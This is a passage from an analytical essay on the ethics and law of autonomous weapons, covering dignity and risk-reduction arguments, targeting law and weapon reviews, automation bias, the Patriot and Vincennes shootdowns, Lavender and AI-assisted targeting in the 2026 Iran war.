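Like an autonomous weapon, an artillery shell cannot grasp the value of a life, and the gunner may never learn whom it killed. A defender of the dignity argument can answer that the gunner, who decided to fire, can grasp that value. But the commander of an autonomous weapon also decided to launch it. Both choose an area without knowing who in it will die. The commander's choice differs mainly in how much she leaves undecided, which is a matter of degree.

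Heyns can accept this, because he objects only to weapons without meaningful human control. If a commander sends a weapon into an area where she knows there are only enemy soldiers, he regards the important decisions as hers. On this view, however, premise 3 is true of far fewer weapons than the slogan about killer robots suggests.

In reply to premise 1, Simpson and Müller argue that respect depends partly on convention. They suggest that artillery once seemed a disrespectful way to kill, but that now only someone nostalgic for medieval chivalry would object to it. They expect objections to robots to fade too as people get used to them, much as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines. But people can also get used to practices that violate dignity, such as slavery. Sharkey notes that many ancient civilisations practised slavery and that people did not always view it as they do now.

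A better version of the objection is that supporters of the dignity argument must explain what a shell and a drone do differently to the person they kill. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow (2016) made some concessions to autonomous targeting in particular settings but still thought that using the weapons failed to show respect for enemy combatants. A reply in the same journal, *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), calls the distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory.

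The dignity argument readily applies to antipersonnel mines. A pressure plate cannot understand anything, and nobody decides at the time whether the person who steps on it should die. The argument would apply even to a mine that recognised enemy soldiers perfectly, whereas an objection based on harm to civilians would not.

Anti-tank mines are a harder case for Heyns because he confines his argument to force against human beings, as opposed to objects, and a tank has a crew. A defender could reply that the mine's sensor never classifies a person as a target, and that a human being has already judged enemy tanks to be fair targets. Both points are true, but they make little difference to the tank's crew.

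A soldier who enjoys killing and thinks of the enemy as vermin may lawfully shoot an enemy rifleman in battle. If premise 1 requires the killer to actually respect the victim, this soldier fails, and a machine does no worse. If it requires only the capacity for respect, he passes, but it is hard to see how a capacity he didn't use benefits the man he shot. It might have led him to show mercy, and that possibility is worth something to people who might otherwise die, but it is worth little with this soldier, and a machine that reliably held its fire would be worth more.

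Killing by machine may still wrong the victim. A cruel soldier's contempt requires a mind, which the machine lacks, so its indifference may be a different kind of wrong. But that difference alone does not show that the machine's indifference is worse, and it would have to be much worse to justify banning machines that saved lives.

### Sharkey's assessment

Sharkey, a computer scientist who favours a ban, thinks that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several ways, but that other weapons and technologies do so too. She also finds the word "dignity" ambiguous, because it can mean a worth that every human being has and nobody can take away, or a standing that humiliation can reduce. Premise 1 seems to need the first meaning, while talk of weapons that "undermine" dignity fits the second better.

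She reports the objections of the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, who ties dignity to a short list of basic rights, including rights not to be severely humiliated and not to be treated merely as a means. He thinks combatants have little ground to complain that their dignity is violated, because they know what war involves. Civilians have a stronger complaint, because dread of unpredictable machines overhead can cause mental suffering severe enough to violate their dignity. But remotely piloted drones can cause the same dread, so this objection does not depend on who or what selects the target.

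Sharkey concludes that opponents of autonomous weapons would be wiser to use several arguments than to rely on dignity alone. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First* recommends the opposite emphasis. Campaigners who say that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians may lose the argument when sensors improve, while better technology is less likely to undermine the principle that only humans should make life-and-death decisions. This is an advantage in a long campaign, but it also means that better evidence about the weapons cannot help persuade anyone who does not already accept the principle.

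If the dignity argument is sound, autonomous weapons must not target people without meaningful human control. Ships could still use Phalanx to shoot at missiles, but a sentry gun in automatic mode would be forbidden to fire at an intruder, even an armed commando whom a human guard could lawfully shoot.

### Acting for the right reasons

In a 2015 article, *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser gave two other arguments against autonomous weapons, which Robillard summarises. One is that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to a set of rules, so nobody can program it into a machine. The other would apply even to a machine that always picked the right target:

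1. It is wrong, other things being equal, to kill someone in war except for the right reasons.
2. An autonomous weapon cannot act for the right reasons.
3. So it is wrong, other things being equal, to have an autonomous weapon do the killing.

Premise 1 has some appeal. Most people would be disturbed to learn that the cruel soldier had joined the army for the chance to kill, even if he never broke a rule.

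Suppose one soldier shoots an enemy rifleman from a bad motive, and a second soldier in the same battle shoots another rifleman reluctantly, to save his comrades. The first soldier's victim does not seem to have any more to complain of than the second's. Simpson and Müller, like most writers on just war, hold that a person who is liable to attack has lost the right not to be killed. If both riflemen were liable, neither soldier violated a right. If both had been surrendering, both soldiers would have done a terrible wrong, and the second soldier's decent motives would not have made his victim any less wronged. A victim's claim concerns what someone does to him. The killer's motive matters when we judge the killer's character, and a machine has no character to judge.

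Motives do matter for predicting what a person will do next. A cruel soldier is more likely to shoot a prisoner when no officer is watching, which is a good reason to keep him out of the army. But that reason concerns his likely conduct, and testers can study a machine's conduct directly.

Premise 2 is also open to doubt. A guided missile has no reasons, but a missile strike can still be made for the right reasons, because the officer who orders it can have them. Purves and his co-authors must assume that choosing a particular target is the machine's own act rather than the last step in carrying out the commander's, which Robillard would deny.

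The argument has the widest scope of those considered here. Read strictly, it counts against every autonomous weapon that kills people, including one whose commander can be held accountable. It is also the easiest to outweigh, because it holds only "other things being equal", so an army may use the weapon if doing so would save enough lives.

### The duty to reduce risk

The opposing moral argument starts from what commanders owe the people they put in danger:

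1. A commander must not expose soldiers or civilians to risks she could avoid without giving up a just aim.
2. In some operations, an autonomous weapon would achieve the aim with less risk than the alternatives.
3. So in those operations she ought to use it.

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that states are obliged to deploy autonomous weapons that obey the laws of war as well as the average system with a human in the loop does. Since remote pilots are already far from the fighting, the main benefits it claims are that fewer people would suffer psychological harm from deciding to kill and fewer young adults would carry the guilt of a wrongful killing.

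If the commander remains answerable for an autonomous weapon, as Himmelreich argues, some of the burden of guilt has only moved up the chain of command. If nobody bears that burden, the army has relieved its soldiers by creating the responsibility gap that Sparrow objects to.

Simpson and Müller are more concerned with civilians on the enemy's side, who never agreed to face these weapons. If country B replaces its soldiers with machines in a war against country A, the obvious complaint is that B has protected its own soldiers by shifting risk onto A's civilians. To test this complaint, Simpson and Müller compare ways of protecting 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death. The first two policies in the table come from the philosopher James Lenman.

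| Policy | Risk to each person afterwards | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| Sacrifice a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Unequal benefit | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| Equal benefit | 1 in 2 million | 10 |

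Sacrificing a minority saves more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it is objectionable because it makes a million people five times worse off. The unequal policy makes nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons could resemble the unequal policy by removing the risk to B's soldiers and reducing the risk to A's civilians. Equal benefit would be fairer, but it isn't available in this war because machines can't entirely remove the risk to A's civilians.

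They therefore require that the weapons pose less risk to A's civilians than an all-human force would, and that this risk be as low as is technologically feasible. B may not make its soldiers safer by adding any risk to A's civilians. Their slogan is "Regulate; don't ban", but they concede that meeting both conditions does not settle the matter, because leaders may be tempted to start more wars if wars are cheap and bloodless.

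Whether any weapon meets the first condition depends on evidence about error rates and on how often the army attacks. If machines halve the chance that an attack kills a civilian, but the army attacks three times as often because it no longer risks its own soldiers, the total risk to civilians rises by half.

The second condition may require more human control than Simpson and Müller suggest. If a weapon is safer than infantry but would be safer still with an operator who checked each target, the version without the operator does not reduce risk as far as feasible. The duty to reduce risk supports removing the operator only where she does not improve safety, or where waiting for her would lead to more deaths than she prevents.

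Simpson and Müller's argument conflicts directly with the dignity argument when an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians than a supervised one. Suppose a fully autonomous weapon would kill ten civilians in a campaign, and the best supervised weapon would kill twenty. Heyns would still forbid the autonomous weapon, although he accepts that saving lives is itself a human-rights concern. He would have to tell the ten additional people who die that they were killed because a machine was not allowed to decide. Simpson and Müller would have to tell the other ten that a machine killed them and that nobody was to blame. The second explanation is unpleasant to give, but using the autonomous weapon seems easier to justify to all twenty beforehand, when none of them knows who will die and it halves each person's risk.

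## The laws of war and the claim that machines would err less

Using machines to reduce risk makes sense only if they make fewer mistakes than people, and their use must also be lawful. The law of war does not expressly require a person to approve each attack. It limits what an attacker may strike and requires certain judgments before an attack, so the legality of an autonomous weapon depends mostly on where a commander uses it and against what.

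Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, replied in 2013 to Human Rights Watch's case for a ban by distinguishing unlawful weapons from the unlawful use of lawful ones. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War were too inaccurate to hit a chosen target in a city, so firing them at cities was unlawful, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. Schmitt argues that a commander could likewise lawfully use an autonomous weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers against tanks in a remote desert, or launch it from a warship on the high seas far from shipping routes. In his view, the weapon would be unlawful in itself only if its makers intended it for places such as cities, where its attacks could not be limited to military targets. Crootof (2015), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Proportionality*, also concludes that the main question is how to regulate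 the use of these weapons.

The ICRC also accepts that some autonomous weapons are lawful, and it agrees with the American government that the legal duties fall on people. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a working paper for the CCW talks, states that the rules "do not impose duties on machines". A weapon therefore doesn't have to understand proportionality, but its commander needs good grounds at launch for expecting its strikes to be lawful. Those grounds are weaker when lawfulness depends on facts that sensors detect poorly.

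### What a sensor would have to recognise

Surrender is hard to recognize because soldiers have no single agreed way to signal it. The ICRC notes that even a white flag is ambiguous, because Belgium and France take it as surrender while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate. Wounded soldiers are also hard to recognize. They may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain, or crawl towards the enemy's line for help, as an attacker might also do.

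Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and whether they are doing so can depend on their purpose. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. Soldiers may attack him during the theft if he is stealing to help the enemy, but not if he is stealing for personal gain, although a camera would record the same theft in either case.

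Schmitt replies that the law does not require certainty. An attacker must presume that a person is a civilian if the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. He thinks software could estimate that doubt from sensor data. Signs that the person is a child would lower the estimated probability that the person is a combatant, and signs that the person is firing a weapon would raise it. Operators would set how much doubt is acceptable, and could allow more in the middle of a battle than in a quiet area.

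Automated target identification would work best for someone launching a missile. It would work badly for a man carrying a rifle, since he may be a farmer guarding his animals or a soldier about to surrender. Even correctly identifying him as a soldier wouldn't establish that he is still fighting.

Human attackers often cannot see surrender or wounds either. Schmitt points out that pilots routinely attack aircraft beyond visual range. The law protects a soldier whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of the fight, so a gunner who shells a distant trench does not break this rule by missing a raised hand. A drone thirty metres from the trench is different because its camera would show the hand to anyone watching. It would be odd if an army could avoid the duty to recognise surrender by having nobody watch the footage. The ICRC adds that attacking people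 with swarms that cannot recognise surrender or wounds may amount to denying quarter, which means fighting so as to leave no survivors.

Military vehicles are easier to recognise, but software with a low error rate can still pick many wrong targets. According to the American paper, it is reasonable to rely on a machine's identification in combat if its rate of false positives is very low and other information supports the identification. Suppose an area contains ten rocket launchers and 1,000 civilian lorries, and the software finds every launcher but mistakes 1% of the lorries for launchers. It will mark ten launchers and ten lorries, so half its targets will be wrong. On a road without civilian traffic, the same software would make none of these mistakes.

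### Weighing a target against civilian deaths

Proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage, and software can help more with estimating the harm. American planners already estimate that harm from the weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the likelihood that people are inside. The estimate determines how senior the officer approving the attack must be, and that officer then judges the military advantage.

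The military advantage of an attack changes during a war. In Schmitt's example, an attack on a command post that will probably kill five civilians yields more at the start of a conflict than when the enemy is close to defeat. He doubted that machines would soon make such assessments well, and suggested that people make them in advance. A commander would set a low limit on the expected civilian harm from attacking a tank. The software could raise the limit if it found a concentration of tanks, or adjust it depending on whether the tank was moving towards the front. Operators would revise the limits as the campaign developed.

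A preset limit expresses a human judgment, much as standing orders do, but it is a judgment about tanks in general. The ICRC insists on a judgment about the particular context, including foreseeable indirect harm. Attacking a tank parked over a hospital's water main could do more civilian harm than attacking the same tank in a field, and the software would need data about the pipe to account for this. Setting the limit at zero would remove most of the need to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, because the weapon would attack only where it predicted no civilian harm. The result would then depend on whether the weapon could detect hidden civilians, such as a family in a cellar.

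Another problem with limits above zero is that the permitted deaths add up across targets. If the limit is two civilian deaths per tank, a swarm that destroys thirty tanks could kill sixty civilians without exceeding it. Whether sixty is excessive depends partly on whether the swarm has made one attack or thirty. The ICRC treats each time a weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. It allows the commander to consider the combined advantage only if the strikes belong together, as when they hit several radars in one air-defence network. The United States maintains that activating a weapon may not be an attack and that a single firing may be only part of one. It would let the commander compare the total risk from activating the weapon with the total expected advantage, which gives her more latitude.

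### Precautions and the choice of weapon

The rule on precautions covers the choice of weapon as well as its use, and Schmitt considers this the key to the whole controversy. Using an autonomous weapon is illegal if a weapon under human control would cause less civilian harm, be just as likely to achieve the aim and not put its operator at significant risk. In his example of the duty to verify targets, a commander must send an unmanned aircraft before launching the autonomous weapon if the aircraft could narrow down where the enemy is and the army can spare it.

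The ICRC takes nearly the same view. If a commander could feasibly have used a slower weapon, she may not excuse the lack of a warning, or of a chance to call off the strike, by saying that hers was too fast. A self-destruct timer alone does not satisfy the duty to take precautions. But the United States points out that the rule can also favour autonomous weapons. If one would attack enemy forces entering an area more selectively than artillery or a marked minefield would, using it might be a precaution the commander ought to take.

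So the law can require either an autonomous weapon or a human-controlled one, depending on which would harm fewer civilians. This makes the comparison of error rates a legal question as well as a moral one. But the rule is easy to evade, because Schmitt's exceptions for military success and the operator's safety can be read broadly. A commander who wants to use the autonomous weapon can usually find some danger to the operator.

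### Should states add new prohibitions?

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target human beings directly. It would restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and to places without civilians. It derives much of this from existing law, which it says already prohibits using a weapon when the user cannot anticipate what it will strike. But states disagree about what the existing rules require, and the ICRC wants new ones to clarify the law and add protections based on ethics.

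It also argues that prohibitions work best when states adopt them early. States renounced certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in the 1990s before armies used them widely, whereas antipersonnel mines were already in wide use when most states banned them. Because armies still use autonomous weapons mainly against objects, a ban on targeting people would now require them to give up little. It would also follow the law on mines, which prohibits antipersonnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines.

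Schmitt thinks existing law is robust enough. He argues that programmers and commanders remain criminally liable, and that a ban could deprive armies of a weapon that would spare civilians. He also considered a ban premature in 2013, when he believed that no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage, and saw little precedent for banning weapons before armies had fielded them. The ICRC's two examples of such bans are more than a century apart, which supports his point about precedent. His point about timing is weaker now, since the ICRC describes the deployment of increasingly autonomous weapons as a fact of current conflicts.

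The United States officially holds that existing law is already a comprehensive framework for autonomous weapons. ThePrint reported in 2026 that Russia and other states agree. Other defenders of the weapons dispute the premise of a ban. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), for example, argues that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly and misunderstand what distinction requires.

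Existing law deals fairly well with the tanks in the desert, because a commander can predict what her weapon will find there. It deals less well with weapons that target people. Schmitt shows that such a weapon could be lawful in an area with no civilians, but an enemy soldier there can still surrender or be wounded after launch. A general duty to act reasonably leaves each army to decide how much risk of attacking such a soldier to accept. The ICRC's ban would take that decision away from armies, but it would also forbid using an automatic sentry gun to stop a mass assault across an empty border zone.

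### Reviewing a weapon whose software changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review new weapons. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Schmitt says customary law obliges every state to review a new weapon before using it.

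A US Air Force instruction that he quotes gives reviewers three questions:

- whether a specific rule bans or restricts the weapon;
- whether its design is calculated to cause superfluous injury;
- whether it is capable of being directed against a specific military objective.

Reviewers generally leave out proportionality and precautions, which depend on the circumstances of each attack. They may therefore approve a weapon that is lawful only if used carefully. The American paper adds that a review is also a chance to check training and procedures. A missile tested for homing in on a target its operator picked may behave unexpectedly if a commander later lets it select its own target.

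Unlike a rifle, a weapon's software may work quite differently a year after its review. Suppose engineers retrain a drone's software on pictures of captured rocket launchers. In tests it now finds 95% of launchers, up from 90%. It has also begun to mistake combine harvesters for launchers, but nobody notices because the test pictures were taken in winter and contain no harvesters. Retraining changes many numerical settings at once, so the engineers cannot show the reviewer one altered rule. The reviewer would have to repeat the tests and think of new ones.

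The ICRC holds that states must review a weapon again if a change affects how it selects or engages targets, and Schmitt thinks any significant modification requires a review. An army that updates its software every week to keep up with enemy camouflage would need about fifty reviews a year under the ICRC's rule, and would be tempted to call each update insignificant. After a year of small updates, the army could be using a weapon that behaves quite differently from the one its lawyers approved.

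The December 2025 draft from the CCW GGE on LAWS singles out modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. However, it says only that states "should" review them, and it encourages states to exchange review practices voluntarily. The problem is worse if a weapon goes on learning after activation, because the version that attacks may never have been tested. The ICRC considers such weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature. An army can avoid this by freezing the software before launch, but it still has to decide which updates to review. Slow reviews can also delay useful fixes. The United States notes that updates can make a weapon better at avoiding civilians, and an army that had discovered the harvester problem would want to correct it that day.

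### Arkin's case for machines without fear or anger

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known argument that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians or prisoners out of fear, anger or a desire for revenge. A machine has none of these motives and does not need to protect its own life, so it can hold its fire until it is more certain of the target. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) similarly argues that robots scouting ahead of a patrol reduce the need for soldiers to return fire at once.

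Arkin's claim is more modest than some of his critics suggest. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (Arkin, 2014) leaves open whether robots can follow the law as well as soldiers. Elsewhere Arkin calls the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable", but recommends the weapons only in limited circumstances, including wars between states and narrow missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the Korean DMZ. *Lethal Autonomous Robots and the Plight of the Noncombatant* (Arkin, 2016) says that using the weapons could become a moral imperative, but warns against deploying them hastily.

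Human Rights Watch objected that compassion restrains soldiers and that a dictator's robots would never refuse to fire on his people. Schmitt answered that emotions have also led to horrendous suffering, in Rwanda, the Balkans and Darfur. But leaders organised much of the killing in those places, and obedient machines would have carried out their orders. A machine's lack of emotion helps when a soldier would have broken a lawful order in anger, but does harm when a soldier might have refused an unlawful one.

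Schmitt's evidence from the field consists of two human errors. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew believed the aircraft was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 two American fighter pilots shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq after flying close to them and mistaking them for Iraqi ones. These cases show that a human in the loop can fail badly even with correct data or a clear view, but not that a machine would have done better. An automatic system set to fire at any unidentified aircraft approaching the ship might have fired at the airliner too, and Patriot's mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft are evidence against trusting machines.

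The 2018 American paper describes some real improvements, but mostly in how accurately weapons hit targets that people have chosen. During the Vietnam War, hundreds of sorties over seven years failed to destroy the Thanh Hoa bridge before a handful of laser-guided bombs succeeded. This is good evidence for guidance systems, but it has little bearing on whether software can tell a bridge full of troops from one full of refugees.

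A fair test would compare people and machines on the same task, in similar places, and count all their engagements as well as their mistakes. Otherwise a gun that fires only at missiles over the sea will seem far less prone to error than infantry in a city. Neither Schmitt nor the American papers provide such a comparison. Schmitt acknowledged that nobody could yet conclude with authority that autonomous weapons would do less harm, but insisted that they might.

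### Five hundred engagements

Even a fair test might not settle the choice. Suppose an army expects to carry out 500 attacks in a campaign. If people choose the targets, they err 4% of the time and make about 20 errors. If machines choose, they err 1% of the time and make about 5. But the machines all run the same software, and there is a 1-in-100 chance that they share a fault that makes all 500 attacks wrong. The fault might come from a bad update or from a trick that the enemy has discovered. The average number of errors with machines is then

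0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 500 = 9.95

or about 10, half the number for people. In 99 campaigns out of 100 the machines do much better than people, and in the other one they make 500 errors.

The average depends heavily on the chance of the shared fault, which is the hardest number to measure. If that chance were 3 in 100 instead of 1, the machines would average about 20 errors and lose their advantage. Thousands of test firings would measure the ordinary 1% error rate well, but they would reveal the shared fault only if the testers happened to recreate the conditions that trigger it. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 3 in 100, the army would need about a hundred independent campaigns without such a fault. The machines in this example are reliable, in that they seldom fail, but not very predictable, because nobody knows which circumstances will make them fail.

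Five hundred errors in one campaign may also do more damage than the same number spread over twenty-five campaigns. When errors are spread out, an army can investigate the first few and change its procedures. If all 500 happen in one night, they could destroy a town or convince a neighbouring state that it is under attack. A government might reasonably accept a higher average number of errors to avoid that risk.

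The machines still halve the average risk to each person in the area, which is the main moral reason for using them. People can also share faults, since a false intelligence report or an unlawful order can misdirect a whole brigade. If there were also a 1-in-100 chance that people got all 500 attacks wrong, their average number of wrong attacks would rise to about 25, and their worst case would be as bad as the machines'.

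The army can reduce the danger by limiting how many attacks it makes before it checks the results. If it sends the machines out in groups of 50 and stops as soon as a group goes wrong, a fault present from the start causes 50 errors instead of 500. The average falls to about 5.5 errors, and the chance of a fault would have to reach one in three before people did as well as the machines. This works only if someone recognises the errors before the next group leaves, so it can't help an army that launches all 500 at once.

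## Whether a supervising person catches the machine's mistakes

An army can stop a faulty weapon early only if somebody notices the fault. Governments usually give this job to an operator or commander who approves each attack, or who watches and can intervene. The evidence on how well people notice faults comes from a few closely investigated accidents, experiments mostly on civilians, and recent wars in which software proposed targets for people to approve.

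### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both people aboard. The battery's crew had decided to launch, so there was a human in the loop.

The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the symbol on the crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radars, heading directly towards them. They sent an identification query by radio and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. Their rules of engagement allowed them to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and they fired.

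The symbol was wrong because the programmed definition of the threat was too broad. Patriot identified hostile missiles partly by their flight profile, and its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. A Tornado descending towards its base met those criteria. The aircraft did not reply to the battery's query because its transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery also could not query it with the simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded that code.

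Patriot's criteria already included the missing reply, so a crew that saw the symbol and then took the lack of a reply as confirmation would have counted the same fact twice.

The board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors, several of which concern the conditions in which the crew worked. The US Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and did not focus their training on recognising false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a better picture of the airspace would probably have let the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. Waiting would probably have prevented the mistake too, because Patriot would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

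It is hard to blame the crew, because waiting would have been fatal if the missile had been real. US Central Command concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). An Australian Army article on The Cove puts the time from the Tornado's classification to its destruction at three minutes, which is longer than the crew had to decide.

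On 2 April another Patriot missile killed Nathan White, an American pilot whose F/A-18 was returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Patriot system had misidentified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Register (2004) discussed the case alongside the Tornado's, but less is publicly known about what this crew saw and how much time they had. By some accounts, the battery was in automatic mode and fired when the crew readied the launchers, though they had not decided to attack.

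### The *Vincennes* in 1988

Crews should not simply trust their displays less. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared. The ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

Schmitt pointed out that the ship's computers correctly showed the airliner climbing while the crew believed it was descending to attack. The crew took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter, although its transponder was sending a civilian code. One person in the command centre had linked it with a military code, and another reported that it was losing altitude. The captain decided to fire a little under four minutes after first regarding the aircraft as a possible threat. The Navy's inquiry attributed the misreading largely to stress and to the crew's expectation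 of an attack.

A general instruction to trust the machine more, or less, would have helped only one of the two crews, because the Patriot crew would have done better to doubt their display and the *Vincennes* crew to read theirs again. Both crews had very little time, thought they would die if they waited, and acted without input from anyone who saw the situation differently. In 1988, the captain of a nearby American frigate, the *Sides*, was following the same aircraft as the *Vincennes* and judged it no threat, but the *Vincennes* fired before he raised an objection.

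### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents show how supervision fails but not how often, because nobody investigates when a crew correctly holds its fire. Experiments can better measure how often it fails. They test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong, and its opposite, algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

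*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final version 2024) tested whether people rely too much or too little on automated advice in a national-security setting. In a preregistered experiment, the researchers gave an identification task to a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Some participants had a human decision aid and others had an AI one, and the researchers described the aid as either highly competent or less so.

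People's responses depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to the algorithm. People who knew a little more showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate their own competence. They also found that the difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and the description of the aid's competence affected the results.

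A short course on AI might therefore make officers worse at catching the machine's mistakes, if it gave them just enough familiarity to stop being wary. This is a guess, because the participants were ordinary adults with nobody's life at stake, and general questions about AI don't measure what an officer learns from using one system for a year. Experiments on serving officers with realistic targeting software would be much better evidence, but few if any are public.

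In a civilian experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had people check facts online with help from AI predictions. Overall, people gave the predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. But they also made less effort when the AI was confident. The same reviewer can therefore override good advice in some cases and accept the AI's confident mistakes in others.

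The best policy in that experiment let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. This is a serious argument against asking people to review everything, because their attention is limited and they spend much of it on cases the machine already has right. But the argument applies poorly to weapons. The Tornado met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, so a rule that sent people only the uncertain cases might well not have sent them that one. A mistaken strike also can't be corrected the next day, as a fact-checking error can.

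### Lavender and the twenty-second review

A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets but does not fire. Because a person formally approves each strike, most proposed rules for autonomous weapons do not apply to it. The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza.

The journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender, the Israeli military's targeting software, in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. He reported that the software marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers spent about twenty seconds on each before authorising a strike, mostly checking that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

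The Israeli military disputes this. According to The Cove, the military acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", designed to aid human analysis, not replace it. It called the published figures "baseless in fact".

Nobody outside the Israeli military can settle the dispute without its records. Six insiders are a substantial source, but they are anonymous, and their figure of twenty seconds per target may apply only to some months or some kinds of target. If the figures are right, the review was close to worthless. One officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, and about 3,700 of those names would be mistakes. Checking that the target is male would catch a militant's file wrongly attached to his wife, but not one attached to a man who had the same name or had bought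 the militant's old phone.

If analysts checked each name against other intelligence, as the military says, the process may have been much better than this, but the military has not published enough for others to tell. The Cove, which takes no side on the numbers, also reports the defence analyst Peter Layton's argument that software of this kind shifts its users' attention towards what it can count and targets that are easier to find, and encourages them to act.

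### Screening 100,000 people

Even a conscientious reviewer may struggle to catch the machine's mistakes when combatants are rare among civilians. Suppose software screens 100,000 people, of whom 2% are combatants. It flags 90% of the combatants and 5% of the civilians, so it makes 1,800 correct flags and 4,900 false ones. The software has classified about 95% of the people correctly, yet nearly three-quarters of those it flagged are civilians.

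| | Combatants | Civilians | Civilians as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone screened | 2,000 | 98,000 | 98% |
| Flagged by the software | 1,800 | 4,900 | 73% |
| After a reviewer removes half the false flags | 1,800 | 2,450 | 58% |
| After a reviewer removes 90% of them | 1,800 | 490 | 21% |

A reviewer who removes half of the civilians wrongly flagged as combatants, and never removes a combatant by mistake, saves 2,450 people from a possible attack, but the list she approves still contains more civilians than combatants.

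More reviewers would help if each were equally likely to catch any error. A second reviewer who caught half of the remaining errors would leave 1,225 civilians, and a chain of five would leave about 150, or 8% of the list. But suppose that half of the false flags come with convincing files. A man might phone a militant every evening, for example, because they are brothers. Reviewers who read the same file will make the same mistake, so five reviewers would leave the same 2,450 civilians on the list as one.

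Time is the other constraint. At twenty seconds per flag, one person could review all 6,700 in about 37 hours. At ten minutes per flag, which is still little time to decide whether to kill someone, the review would take about 1,100 hours, or a forty-hour week for 28 people.

Better software would ease the problem, but it would need a very low false-positive rate. If 2% of the population are combatants, the software could flag no more than about 200 of the 98,000 civilians, or 0.2%, to bring the share of wrong flags down to the 10% reported for Lavender. The reported 10% also depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant. If they used a loose definition, they would have missed some errors.

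### AI-assisted targeting in Iran and the school in Minab

The United States used decision-support software heavily in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The Maven Smart System, developed by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose the weapons for attacking them. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was used with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of over 340 a day.

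On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound.

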